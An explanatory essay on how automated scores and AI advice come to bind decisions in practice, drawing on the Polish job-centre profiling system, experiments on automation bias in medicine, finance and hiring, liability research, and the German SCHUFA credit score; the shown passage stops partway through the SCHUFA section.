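# When claimed expertise makes an automated system's outputs binding in practice

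## What it means for an output to bind in practice

Governments, insurers, lenders and online platforms use automated systems to inform decisions about people. Such a system takes in data about a person (the decision subject) and produces an output, such as a score, forecast, flag or recommendation. Often no rule makes the output final, and an official or employee (the reviewer) still makes the decision. An output is binding in practice when people follow it anyway, even when the reviewer or the decision subject would have judged otherwise.

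In 2014, for example, the Polish government introduced software in job centres that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, the software scored each person on 24 items of data, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment, and proposed a profile. About two thirds of people fell into the second profile, which received most of the resources. Around 30% fell into the third, meant for those with serious difficulties such as chronic disease or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them. Clerks could refuse the proposed profile, but in early statistics they did so in just under 1% of cases.

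Mostly, the clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In many areas, clerks treated the computed profile as the decision, while in others they used it as one part of a wider assessment.

### Claim, belief and reliability

The evidence does not support the explanation that clerks followed the software because they trusted it. In the Polish government's own evaluation, reported by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) draws on interviews, documents and statistics, and describes staff who were critical of the algorithm yet reluctant to overrule it. It attributes this partly to policy and to how the offices worked. *How Context Matters*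 (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds professional and technical factors, and argues that earlier research focused too narrowly on the mental limits that lead people to over-rely on machines. Both studies concern the same Polish system, so they show that this pattern exists but not how common it is.

The Polish case shows the difference between claimed expertise, people's belief in that claim, and the system's actual reliability. Claimed expertise means any statement or signal that a system's judgment is better than its user's, such as an accuracy figure, a credential or an official endorsement. In Poland, the state itself endorsed the tool by adopting it for its job centres. Belief in the tool's expertise was weak, and the country's Supreme Audit Office reviewed the system and found it ineffective and liable to lead to discrimination, but its outputs still prevailed.

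People can also believe a system is more reliable than it is. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports a lie-detection experiment that gave people AI advisers of low, medium and high quality. Participants who knew nothing about an adviser's quality switched to its guess about equally often whichever one they had. Once they learned the quality, they relied less on the two weaker advisers and no less on the best. An honest statement of accuracy thus brought belief closer to reliability, and an inflated one could presumably move it further away.

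### From a reason to believe to a right to be obeyed

A forecaster who predicts a storm gives a harbour master a reason to believe that one is coming. The forecaster may know far more about weather than the harbour master but has no power to close the port. The harbour master has that power, and a right to be obeyed by the ships in the port. Philosophers call the forecaster's standing epistemic authority and the harbour master's practical authority.

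*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority. Under this definition, a source is an authority for a person, in a given domain and at a given time, if it is in a much better position to know, is able and prepared to help that person find out, and the person correctly believes this. A risk score might therefore be an authority for a clerk in the first week of the job but not for a colleague with twenty years' experience. A source that people wrongly trust does not qualify, although other accounts require only that people regard the source as superior. The gap between perceived and real authority matters a great deal in the credit, insurance and welfare cases, because a deployer (the organisation that uses a system to deal with people) can make a system seem to be an authority when it is not.

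Practical authority comes from a role. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, give the example of a boss, who may properly give orders to an employee, while the employee may not give orders to the boss. This is so even when the employee knows more.

Yet advice can work like an order even when no one has given the adviser the right to command. Suppose the port's owners require the harbour master to write a justification whenever the port stays open against the forecast, and the insurers read those justifications after every accident. Even if the harbour master judges that the storm will pass to the north, he or she now has a reason to close the port that has nothing to do with the weather. The Polish clerks who feared their supervisors were in a similar position.

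An output can also become binding in practice because the people who receive it cannot check it. In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira borrows legal scholar Yoav Dotan's notion of "avoidance deference", in which one court accepts another's conclusion and deliberately does not engage with its reasoning, sometimes because it feels it lacks the expertise. The conclusion then becomes part of a new judgment and carries a court's full authority, although the second court has not examined it. Similarly, a reviewer who signs off on a score they cannot reconstruct gives it their authority without having checked how it was reached.

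The process can start well before anyone signs. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that authority often begins when a system defines what the decision is about, turning need into a predicted cost and merit into a score. In Poland, staff had to choose one of 22 options to record what each person said was their main obstacle to returning to work. A clerk who later refused the proposed profile would still have based that judgment on a description in the system's terms.

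In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) describes automatic authorities as computational systems used to exercise power over people by largely settling what they may know, what they may have and which options they face. On his account, having power over people means, at a minimum, being able to get them to do what they would not otherwise do, whether by changing their prospects, their options, or their beliefs and desires. That power can work without changing beliefs helps explain how an output can govern people who think little of it. Where designers or deployers keep effective control of a system, Lazar attributes the power to them and treats the software as their tool. His category is broader than systems whose outputs bind in practice, since it also includes search engines, social media feeds and fully automatic penalties.

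Lazar offers a test for when such power is justified. It must serve good ends, follow a proper procedure, and lie with people who have the authority to use it. Lazar's example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Smartphone tracing apps needed a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support manual tracing by health officials. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that the choice belonged to the public health authorities of democratic states.

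Lazar argues that even when an output is accurate and the result fair, the decision subject can still object that another party has power over them and that they had no say. Good results might outweigh this objection, Lazar concedes, but they do not remove it. Its weight depends on the stakes, which on this account grow with the degree of power over a person, how much of the person's life it covers, and how many people are subject to the same few decision-makers. A film recommendation involves little power over a person and covers little of their life. Reviewers who see one file at a time can easily overlook how many people are affected. Lazar notes that in COMPAS, the American reoffending score, the supplier's single choice of how to define fairness affects thousands of cases.

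### Replacing one's own reasons, or weighing them

How far should a reviewer follow a system that does deserve epistemic authority? The philosopher Linda Zagzebski and others have argued that a human expert's word should preempt, or replace, one's own reasons. Lange calls the same view about machines "AI Preemptionism". On this view, the user should let a recognised authority's output replace whatever they had independently thought for or against the conclusion.

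The argument for following every output rests on track records. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer working alone would manage 750. The reviewer gets 900 right by following every output. If the reviewer overrules 50 outputs, each change either corrects a mistake or spoils a correct answer, so the total improves only if more than 25 of those outputs were wrong. A reviewer who was no good at spotting the system's mistakes and picked the 50 at random would correct about five errors, spoil about 45 correct answers and finish with about 860 right.

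The main objection is that even a reliable source may have missed something that a less expert person knows. For example, a caseworker may have learned this morning that an applicant has recovered from an illness, which a score computed from last month's records cannot reflect. Lange argues that the danger is greater with machines than with human experts, because users who can see a system's good record but not its reasoning may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. Two further worries are that people who get most of their information through automated systems may find it hard to notice when those systems have gone wrong, and that a doctor who drops his or her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis gets no other reasoning to replace it.

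Lange therefore proposes a total-evidence view, on which an output counts as one reason, often a weighty one, among all the reasons a person has. On this view, a user defers by default but should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, if there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or if the user has independent reasons that plausibly did not factor into the output.

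The track-record argument again counts against this view, because weighing gives the weaker judgement influence again and a reviewer may see exceptions where there are none. Limiting departures to four grounds is a fair answer, but it means that when none of the grounds applies, the user does exactly what a preemptionist would do. The two views then differ in practice only if reviewers can recognise the grounds when they arise, which takes time, information about past errors and the freedom to use both. Lange accepts that the account is demanding and that few current systems would qualify as authorities under it. Narrow medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come close.

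The total-evidence view seems better than preemption for decisions about individual people. The arithmetic case for preemption is strongest when the system and the reviewer look at the same evidence, and a reviewer who has met the applicant or read the letters often has more. But both views are about what a person should believe, and under either one, fear of a supervisor is not a reason to think an output is correct.

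### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Organisations tend to use the acceptance rate, the share of all outputs that the final decisions follow, to show how their reviewers use a system. A high rate does not prove that the output binds, because reviewers may have agreed with the system from the start.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people rely on AI advice, defines two measures that distinguish these possibilities. The agreement fraction, another name for the acceptance rate, is the share of all decisions that match the system's output. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the person switched to the system's output, counting only those where their first judgement differed from it. As the study points out, cases without initial disagreement do not clearly signal reliance.

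Imagine two offices that each handle 1,000 cases.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer already agreed with the output | 900 | 600 |
| Reviewer at first disagreed | 100 | 400 |
| Reviewer disagreed, then gave way | 60 | 360 |
| Reviewer disagreed and held firm | 40 | 40 |
| Acceptance rate | 96% | 96% |
| Switch fraction | 60% | 90% |

Both offices can truthfully report that their staff accept 96% of outputs and overrule 4%. But the output changed the result for 60 people in the first office and 360 in the second, where reviewers who disagreed with it accepted it anyway nine times out of ten.

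Let *g* be the share of cases in which reviewers initially agree with the output, and let *s* be the switch fraction. If reviewers who initially agree never change their minds, the acceptance rate equals *g* + (1 − *g*) × *s*. An acceptance rate of 96% is therefore compatible with any switch fraction from zero to 96%. The switch fraction is zero if reviewers initially agreed in 96% of cases and never switched in the rest, and 96% if they initially disagreed in every case.

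The two measures also diverge in real data. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people took advice from panels of AI advisers. In one condition where the panel was not unanimous, average agreement with the advice was similar on two tasks, at 90% and 85%, but the switch fractions were 74% and 38%.

Few offices ask reviewers to write down a judgement before they see the output, so the switch fraction often can't be measured directly. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to estimate it using a comparison group that decides the same cases without the system. If 40% of that group disagree with a given output, but only 10% of reviewers who see the output do, the estimated switch fraction is 30/40, or 75%. This is a group average, so it doesn't show which reviewers switched.

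A high switch fraction is not in itself a fault, since following a reliable system may be right. Ferreira compares it to a child who doesn't understand the danger of a hot stove but avoids a burn by keeping away because a parent said so. Ferreira calls this mere conformity, as opposed to the knowing conformity of someone who understands the reason, and defends it provided the guidance leads to the right result. Because that condition needs testing, *Beyond AI advice* calculates the switch fraction separately for correct and incorrect advice. Suppose the question is yes or no. If the output was right in 300 of the 360 cases in which the second office gave way, its reviewers gained 300 correct decisions and lost 60. If the output was right in only 20 of the first office's 60 cases, that office gained 20 and lost 40. Yielding therefore improved the second office's results, even though it yielded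 more often, and worsened the first's. The worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without adequate checking, including when it is wrong. Experiments have measured how strong this bias is under various conditions.

Even a well-measured switch fraction does not show why people switched, because it counts reviewers whom the output persuaded together with those who wanted to avoid an argument. It also misses some of what happens before the output appears. The Polish override figure implies an acceptance rate of about 99%, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also found staff working around the algorithm without openly correcting it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, their 2018 article, suggests where they had room to do this, since counsellors themselves chose the standardised answers to 16 of the 24 questions. A counsellor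 who chooses answers with a profile in mind and then accepts that profile is counted as complying with the algorithm. The 99% therefore probably overstates how far the software bound staff in some offices, and it cannot by itself establish that the software bound them in the others. What staff said about the system while they continued to accept its results is stronger evidence.

### What it takes to contest an output

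None of these measures covers the decision subject, who may comply (pay, leave, plead guilty, follow the advice) whether or not they agree. The subject needs contestability, which is the practical ability to learn of an output, dispute it, and have its effects undone. They must be told that an output played a part in the decision and given reasons specific enough to answer. The dispute must reach a reviewer with the power to change the result. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) includes both competence and authority in its definition of human intervention, and a reviewer who is afraid to depart from the output has that authority only formally. There must also be a remedy, because by the time a challenge succeeds the person may already have paid the money or lost the training place. If any one of these is missing, the others are worth much less.

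Unemployed people in Poland were poorly placed to contest the profile that software assigned them. According to AlgorithmWatch, the law gave them no right to learn how the software had determined their situation, to challenge the result or to demand that a human intervene, although many did complain through administrative law. The Berlin research institute HIIG adds that applicants did not know the nature of the mechanism, and that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, had to go to court before it could publish the questions and the scoring rules. In 2018 the Constitutional Court found a breach of the constitution because parliament, not the government, should have set the scope of the data. The case did not concern whether the software had put any particular person in the wrong profile. The government moved to abolish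 the system by December 2019.

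## Experiments on when people follow a system's advice

Unlike most offices, researchers can find out what a reviewer would have decided without the system's output, and they can plant errors to see how many people catch them. Many of the experiments on trained professionals come from medicine, where researchers can usually establish the right answer.

### Wrong advice given to trained people

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published a study of 27 radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images). Each read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but no such product existed. All of the first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the supposed system a good track record. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*,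 a 2026 review that describes the study as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, gives these shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table exaggerates the damage from wrong suggestions because it compares them with right suggestions instead of with no suggestion. For example, if a radiologist rated 60% of mammograms correctly alone, 80% with right suggestions and 20% with wrong ones, the two columns would differ by 60 points. Wrong suggestions would account for 40 of those points, and the help from right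 suggestions for the other 20.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, avoids this problem because its nine readers also looked at the brain scans without AI. Some of the AI's marks pointed to an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, where there was none. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks in view. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few participants, one unusually cautious or trusting reader could have changed the result for a whole group.

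More recent trials use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

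Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the others, the second group lost about 28 points on each flawed case. Neither group worked without ChatGPT, which is also a limitation of the mammography study. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped even though it didn't make physicians immune to the errors.

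Other doctors resisted wrong advice much better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases. Three of the four groups also received diagnoses from the language model GPT-4. The researchers planted no errors, so any wrong diagnoses were GPT-4's own. When GPT-4 gave a wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, radiologists gave the same answer in 25% to 31% of cases. When it gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses and the first was wrong, they gave that first answer in 63% to 80% of cases. The format of the advice might explain the difference, but so might the cases, because GPT-4 made between four and seven mistakes per format, and not always on the same patients.

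In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's assessment. When they changed the rating itself, the reasons were split fairly evenly: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than their own first judgement, or the reason was unclear. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. Some trainees were therefore responding to evidence they had missed, while others were deferring to the AI's perceived expertise.

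### The same advice with a different claim attached

To test the effect of claimed expertise, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only what people are led to believe about it. Few experiments do this, and some of those measure what people think of the advice rather than what they do with it.

The cleanest test of labels is *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), in which 285 American adults rated advice on personal finance problems. The facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning stayed the same, while the wording imitated an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum. Independently of the wording, some participants saw a correct label, some a false one and some none.

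A false label raised the ratings of AI-style advice for overall quality and for how well it fitted the person's situation, by 0.42 standard deviations each. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating with a false label was higher than roughly two thirds of the ratings without one. The other eight ratings, including participants' stated intention to rely on the advice, did not rise. Wording affected more of the ratings than the false label did. Without any labels, people rated planner-style advice above AI-style advice on eight of the ten, including intention to rely on it. A system that writes like a professional might therefore gain authority without claiming a credential. But participants had no money at stake, and the link to real financial decisions is a guess.

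Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) ran a stronger test of displayed reasoning in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. They had 752 people play hiring managers and paid them for each correct decision. For every candidate, participants saw education and experience scores, made an initial decision, received a language model's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, followed by the recommendation. Two other groups also saw the model's reasoning, in a brief or an extensive version.

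After 20 candidates, participants also saw a third score, for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others in determining who was a good hire. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. This put participants in the position of a caseworker who has learned something that isn't in the system's records.

Displayed reasoning made people agree with the AI more often in both halves of the experiment. In the first half, agreement was 88.7% without reasoning and 90.7% with the extensive version. In the second half, it was 77.3% without reasoning, 81.3% with the brief version and 81.7% with the extensive one. The largest difference is about one extra decision in 20. The personality score improved accuracy in all groups, but by 18.2 points in the group without reasoning and only 15.0 in the group with the extensive version. Chen and colleagues conclude that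 displayed reasoning leads people to use less of their own knowledge. Some of the gap may instead be because displayed reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half, which left them less room to improve.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) looked at whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. High school graduates judged a language model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw the answers presented differently. The last column of this table is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

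| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues describe reasoning and one-sided arguments as persuasive but not informative. That seems too harsh for full reasoning, which made people in their study much more willing to accept correct answers and hardly more willing to accept wrong ones. The one-sided argument looks worse and presenting both sides looks best, but the groups were so small that differences of a few points could easily be chance.

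People's ability to check a system's reasoning seems to matter a great deal to whether they trust it and follow its advice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who spotted a planted flaw in a model's reasoning reported much less trust in it, while those who missed the flaw trusted the reasoning almost as much as sound reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. Explanations increased automation bias among lay participants, while experienced doctors were better at resisting incorrect advice.

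The radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues fit this pattern. Those who received GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI, and they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who got its diagnoses without an explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it produced the reasoning (80% of cases, against 75%), so the experiment did not isolate the effect of displaying it. On cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning gave no significant advantage.

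Lack and colleagues theorise about why a system's reasoning can persuade people who cannot evaluate it. They suggest that text that sounds like a person thinking makes a system seem capable of judgement, and that a belief that machines are objective or superior then makes its judgement seem worth deferring to. They present no new data, but they describe an earlier study in which some clinicians who saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts responded that "the model must know something I don't".

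Claims about accuracy can also reduce deference. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning. The trial does not show how much the accuracy figure contributed, because the same physicians also saw the scores and colours. In the lie-detection experiment discussed earlier, a statement of quality was enough by itself. Neither experiment tested inflated figures.

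### When rejecting advice could count against the reviewer

A reviewer who doubts an output may still follow it to avoid blame. In May 2025, Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* on how people judge a radiologist who misses an abnormality. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the more than 1,300 participants were more likely to hold the radiologist legally responsible if an AI had detected the abnormality. Penn State adds that mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if the radiologist had disagreed with it.

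A simple calculation shows how this blame can change a decision. Suppose an AI flags a possible brain bleed, and the radiologist, having looked carefully, thinks there is a probability *q* that the bleed is real. Acting on a false alarm would cost the radiologist *c*, perhaps some time and a mild complaint. Dismissing a real bleed would cost *L*, perhaps a lawsuit. If the radiologist considers only these personal costs, following the flag is the safer choice whenever

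*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *c*, or equivalently *q* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If *L* is nine times *c*, the radiologist will follow any flag that seems more than 10% likely to be right. If having the AI's flag on the record makes a jury harsher and doubles *L*, the threshold drops to about 5%. A radiologist who is 93% sure that there is no bleed would have dismissed the possibility under the old threshold, but will now follow the flag.

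Some of this caution is good for patients, because missing a brain bleed is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. But the extra caution here comes from having an AI's opinion on the record, and the harm to the patient is the same with or without that opinion. The effect can also hurt patients, because a radiologist who agrees with an AI that found nothing has some protection from blame, and so has less reason to keep looking.

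AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that people judged the radiologist less severely when they knew the AI's error rates. Reviewers may therefore find it easier to defend departing from a system's advice if its deployer publishes error rates, and harder if the deployer advertises only the system's successes.

Verdicts also depended on how many times the radiologist read the scan. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up in which the researchers gave nearly 300 mock jurors a case where a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, even though the mistake and the injury were the same. A second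 reading protects the radiologist, but a busy department may not have time for it.

The experiments used hypothetical cases, and AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up cannot predict real-world outcomes. They measured the judgements of mock jurors, not the behaviour of radiologists. They therefore show that a radiologist's fear of blame would be reasonable, but not how often it changes a diagnosis.

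### Human oversight of biased recommendations

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight partly to protect people's fundamental rights. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight prevents discrimination. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

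The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work and decided how much of a loan to return. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire or to lend to, and were paid according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. They could see each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the professionals who used it that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

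The professionals followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

The recommendations still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. A weak influence on individual choices can clearly shift outcomes for a group if it always pushes in the same direction. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that reviewers have kept a system's bias out of their decisions.

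The Commission's own summaries are both accurate but emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers largely ignored the advice, and EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its designers had made it fair.

Gaudeul and colleagues also connect their findings to selective adherence, people's tendency to follow advice that supports what they already believe. They cite work on public officials by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc and by Selten and colleagues, who found that street-level bureaucrats trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. Selective adherence would be particularly troubling in oversight, because a prejudiced reviewer could accept biased outputs and change only fair ones.

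The Joint Research Centre's experiment provides limited support for this. Before making any choices, the professionals stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences predicted their decisions. But the preferences influenced people who decided alone as much as people who had either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, which seems right, although the AI did not make those preferences any stronger.

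In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals described pressures that the experiment had not included. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own sense of fairness, they put their employer first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and feedback on whether its recommendations had been correct.

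### Why people sometimes abandon good advice

The low rate of following the system's advice in Italy and Germany is an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject such advice even when following it would give better results. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. But Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people favoured algorithmic judgement over human judgement.

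Whether people find out that the advice was wrong helps explain the conflict. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability and then discuss five of them with a language model. The model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options.

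When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the model that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, participants had no reliable way to tell the two models apart, and the rates were 38% and 48%, respectively. Most participants trusted the model at first, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

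In many offices, people never get such evidence. A company does not see how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a mistaken accusation may look like a correct one unless somebody successfully disputes it. Algorithm aversion is unlikely to protect anyone in these cases because it follows visible mistakes. Repeated experience does not always help either. A commentary in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, despite an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The same commentary mentions child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, so professionals can sometimes catch mistakes.

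People also reject advice, including good advice, because they are confident in their own expertise. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research by Jussupow and colleagues on radiologists. Novices were more easily misled by incorrect recommendations, while experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct ones, especially when these contradicted their first diagnosis.

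Investors showed a similar pattern in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), in which 240 participants received investment advice from an AI. The more experienced participants moved less towards the advice than the less experienced ones, although they gave the AI higher ratings for moral trust. The Polish clerks, by contrast, thought little of their software but accepted its profiles. Asking people whether they trust a system is evidently a poor way to find out whether they follow it.

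Failing to benefit from good advice can also do harm. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that these physicians had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without the model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have dismissed its good answers, and others may have asked it the wrong questions, but the scores do not show how often either happened.

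People are most likely to follow a wrong output when they have little experience, cannot check the answer and do not learn about mistakes. They are more likely to reject a correct output when they have formed their own view, consider themselves competent and have recently seen the system fail. Seeing the system's reasoning can make people more or less likely to follow its output, depending on whether they can evaluate that reasoning.

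### From the laboratory to the office

These conditions don't simply carry over to a benefits office or a bank. The experiments often had a very high share of wrong advice, such as 12 of 40 suggestions in the later part of the mammography study and half of the recommendations in the trial in Pakistan. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them. A working system may be wrong much less often, and reviewers who have gone weeks without seeing an error might stop looking for them. But they might also learn the system's weaknesses better than anyone could in an afternoon.

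The experiments also differ from offices in their incentives. Chen and colleagues and the Joint Research Centre paid participants for good decisions, whereas an office may reward speed, require a written reason for each departure from the system's advice or hold only the dissenter responsible. The liability experiments do address blame, but they studied the people who assign it rather than the reviewers who risk it. None of the experiments described here measured what reviewers do when they privately doubt an output but rejecting it is harder or riskier than accepting it. The Polish clerks were in this situation, and experiments on belief alone would probably have underestimated how often they complied.

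Real settings can also reduce deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in actual medical practice, in which a chatbot assisted with consultations and researchers looked for signs that doctors were adopting its text or assessments. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results are evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence against doctors occasionally adopting the chatbot's errors, since a few wrong diagnoses could go unnoticed among many ordinary notes.

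The experiments also end when the reviewer has decided. No patient in the mammography study received a wrong result, and no rejected applicant in Italy or Germany could ask for reasons or appeal. In a real office, a successful appeal is one of the few ways a reviewer might learn that an output was wrong. If the people affected comply without challenging the output, the reviewer doesn't get that feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people needed feedback before they stopped following bad advice.

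## The SCHUFA credit score and the legal test for a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that collects data on how people pay their bills and supplies banks, shops and landlords with scores. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the consumer federation vzbv notes that SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, almost the entire adult population. Opening a current account or signing a mobile phone contract regularly leads to a check. According to PPC Land's *German court permits telecoms to share customer data with SCHUFA for fraud*, SCHUFA processes more than 165 million checks a year, and only 2.7 million of these are people looking up their own data.

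SCHUFA can't refuse anyone a loan, because the lender makes that decision. The system and the reviewer are therefore in different companies, unlike in the Polish job centres. Courts have had to settle whether the company that calculates a score can count as the decision-maker when another company sends the refusal.

### How a group's past becomes a person's score

According to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, case C-634/21), SCHUFA assigns each person to a group of others with comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group did. The share of the group that paid as agreed gives the probability that the person will pay.

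Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, lists the types of data that SCHUFA's older scores draw on:

- general data, such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses
- past payment defaults
- credit activity in the previous year, such as credit card applications
- the amount of credit in use
- the length of the person's credit history
- in some circumstances, address data

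SCHUFA has no information about income, as ZDFheute points out in *BGH prüft Auskunftsanspruch*. SCHUFA also calculates different scores for different industries. Blasek (2025) gives an example with a general "base score" of 99.62%, a score of 9,955 for banks and one of 9,988 for online and mail-order shops.

Suppose that 1,000 people once had data like an applicant's and 940 of them paid as agreed, so the applicant's score is 94%. A lender earns €100 on each loan that a customer repays and loses €1,900 on each loan that fails. If it lent to 100 people with this score, it could expect to earn €9,400 from the 94 who repaid and lose €11,400 on the other six. The lender therefore does better to refuse all 100, and would break even only at a score of 95%.

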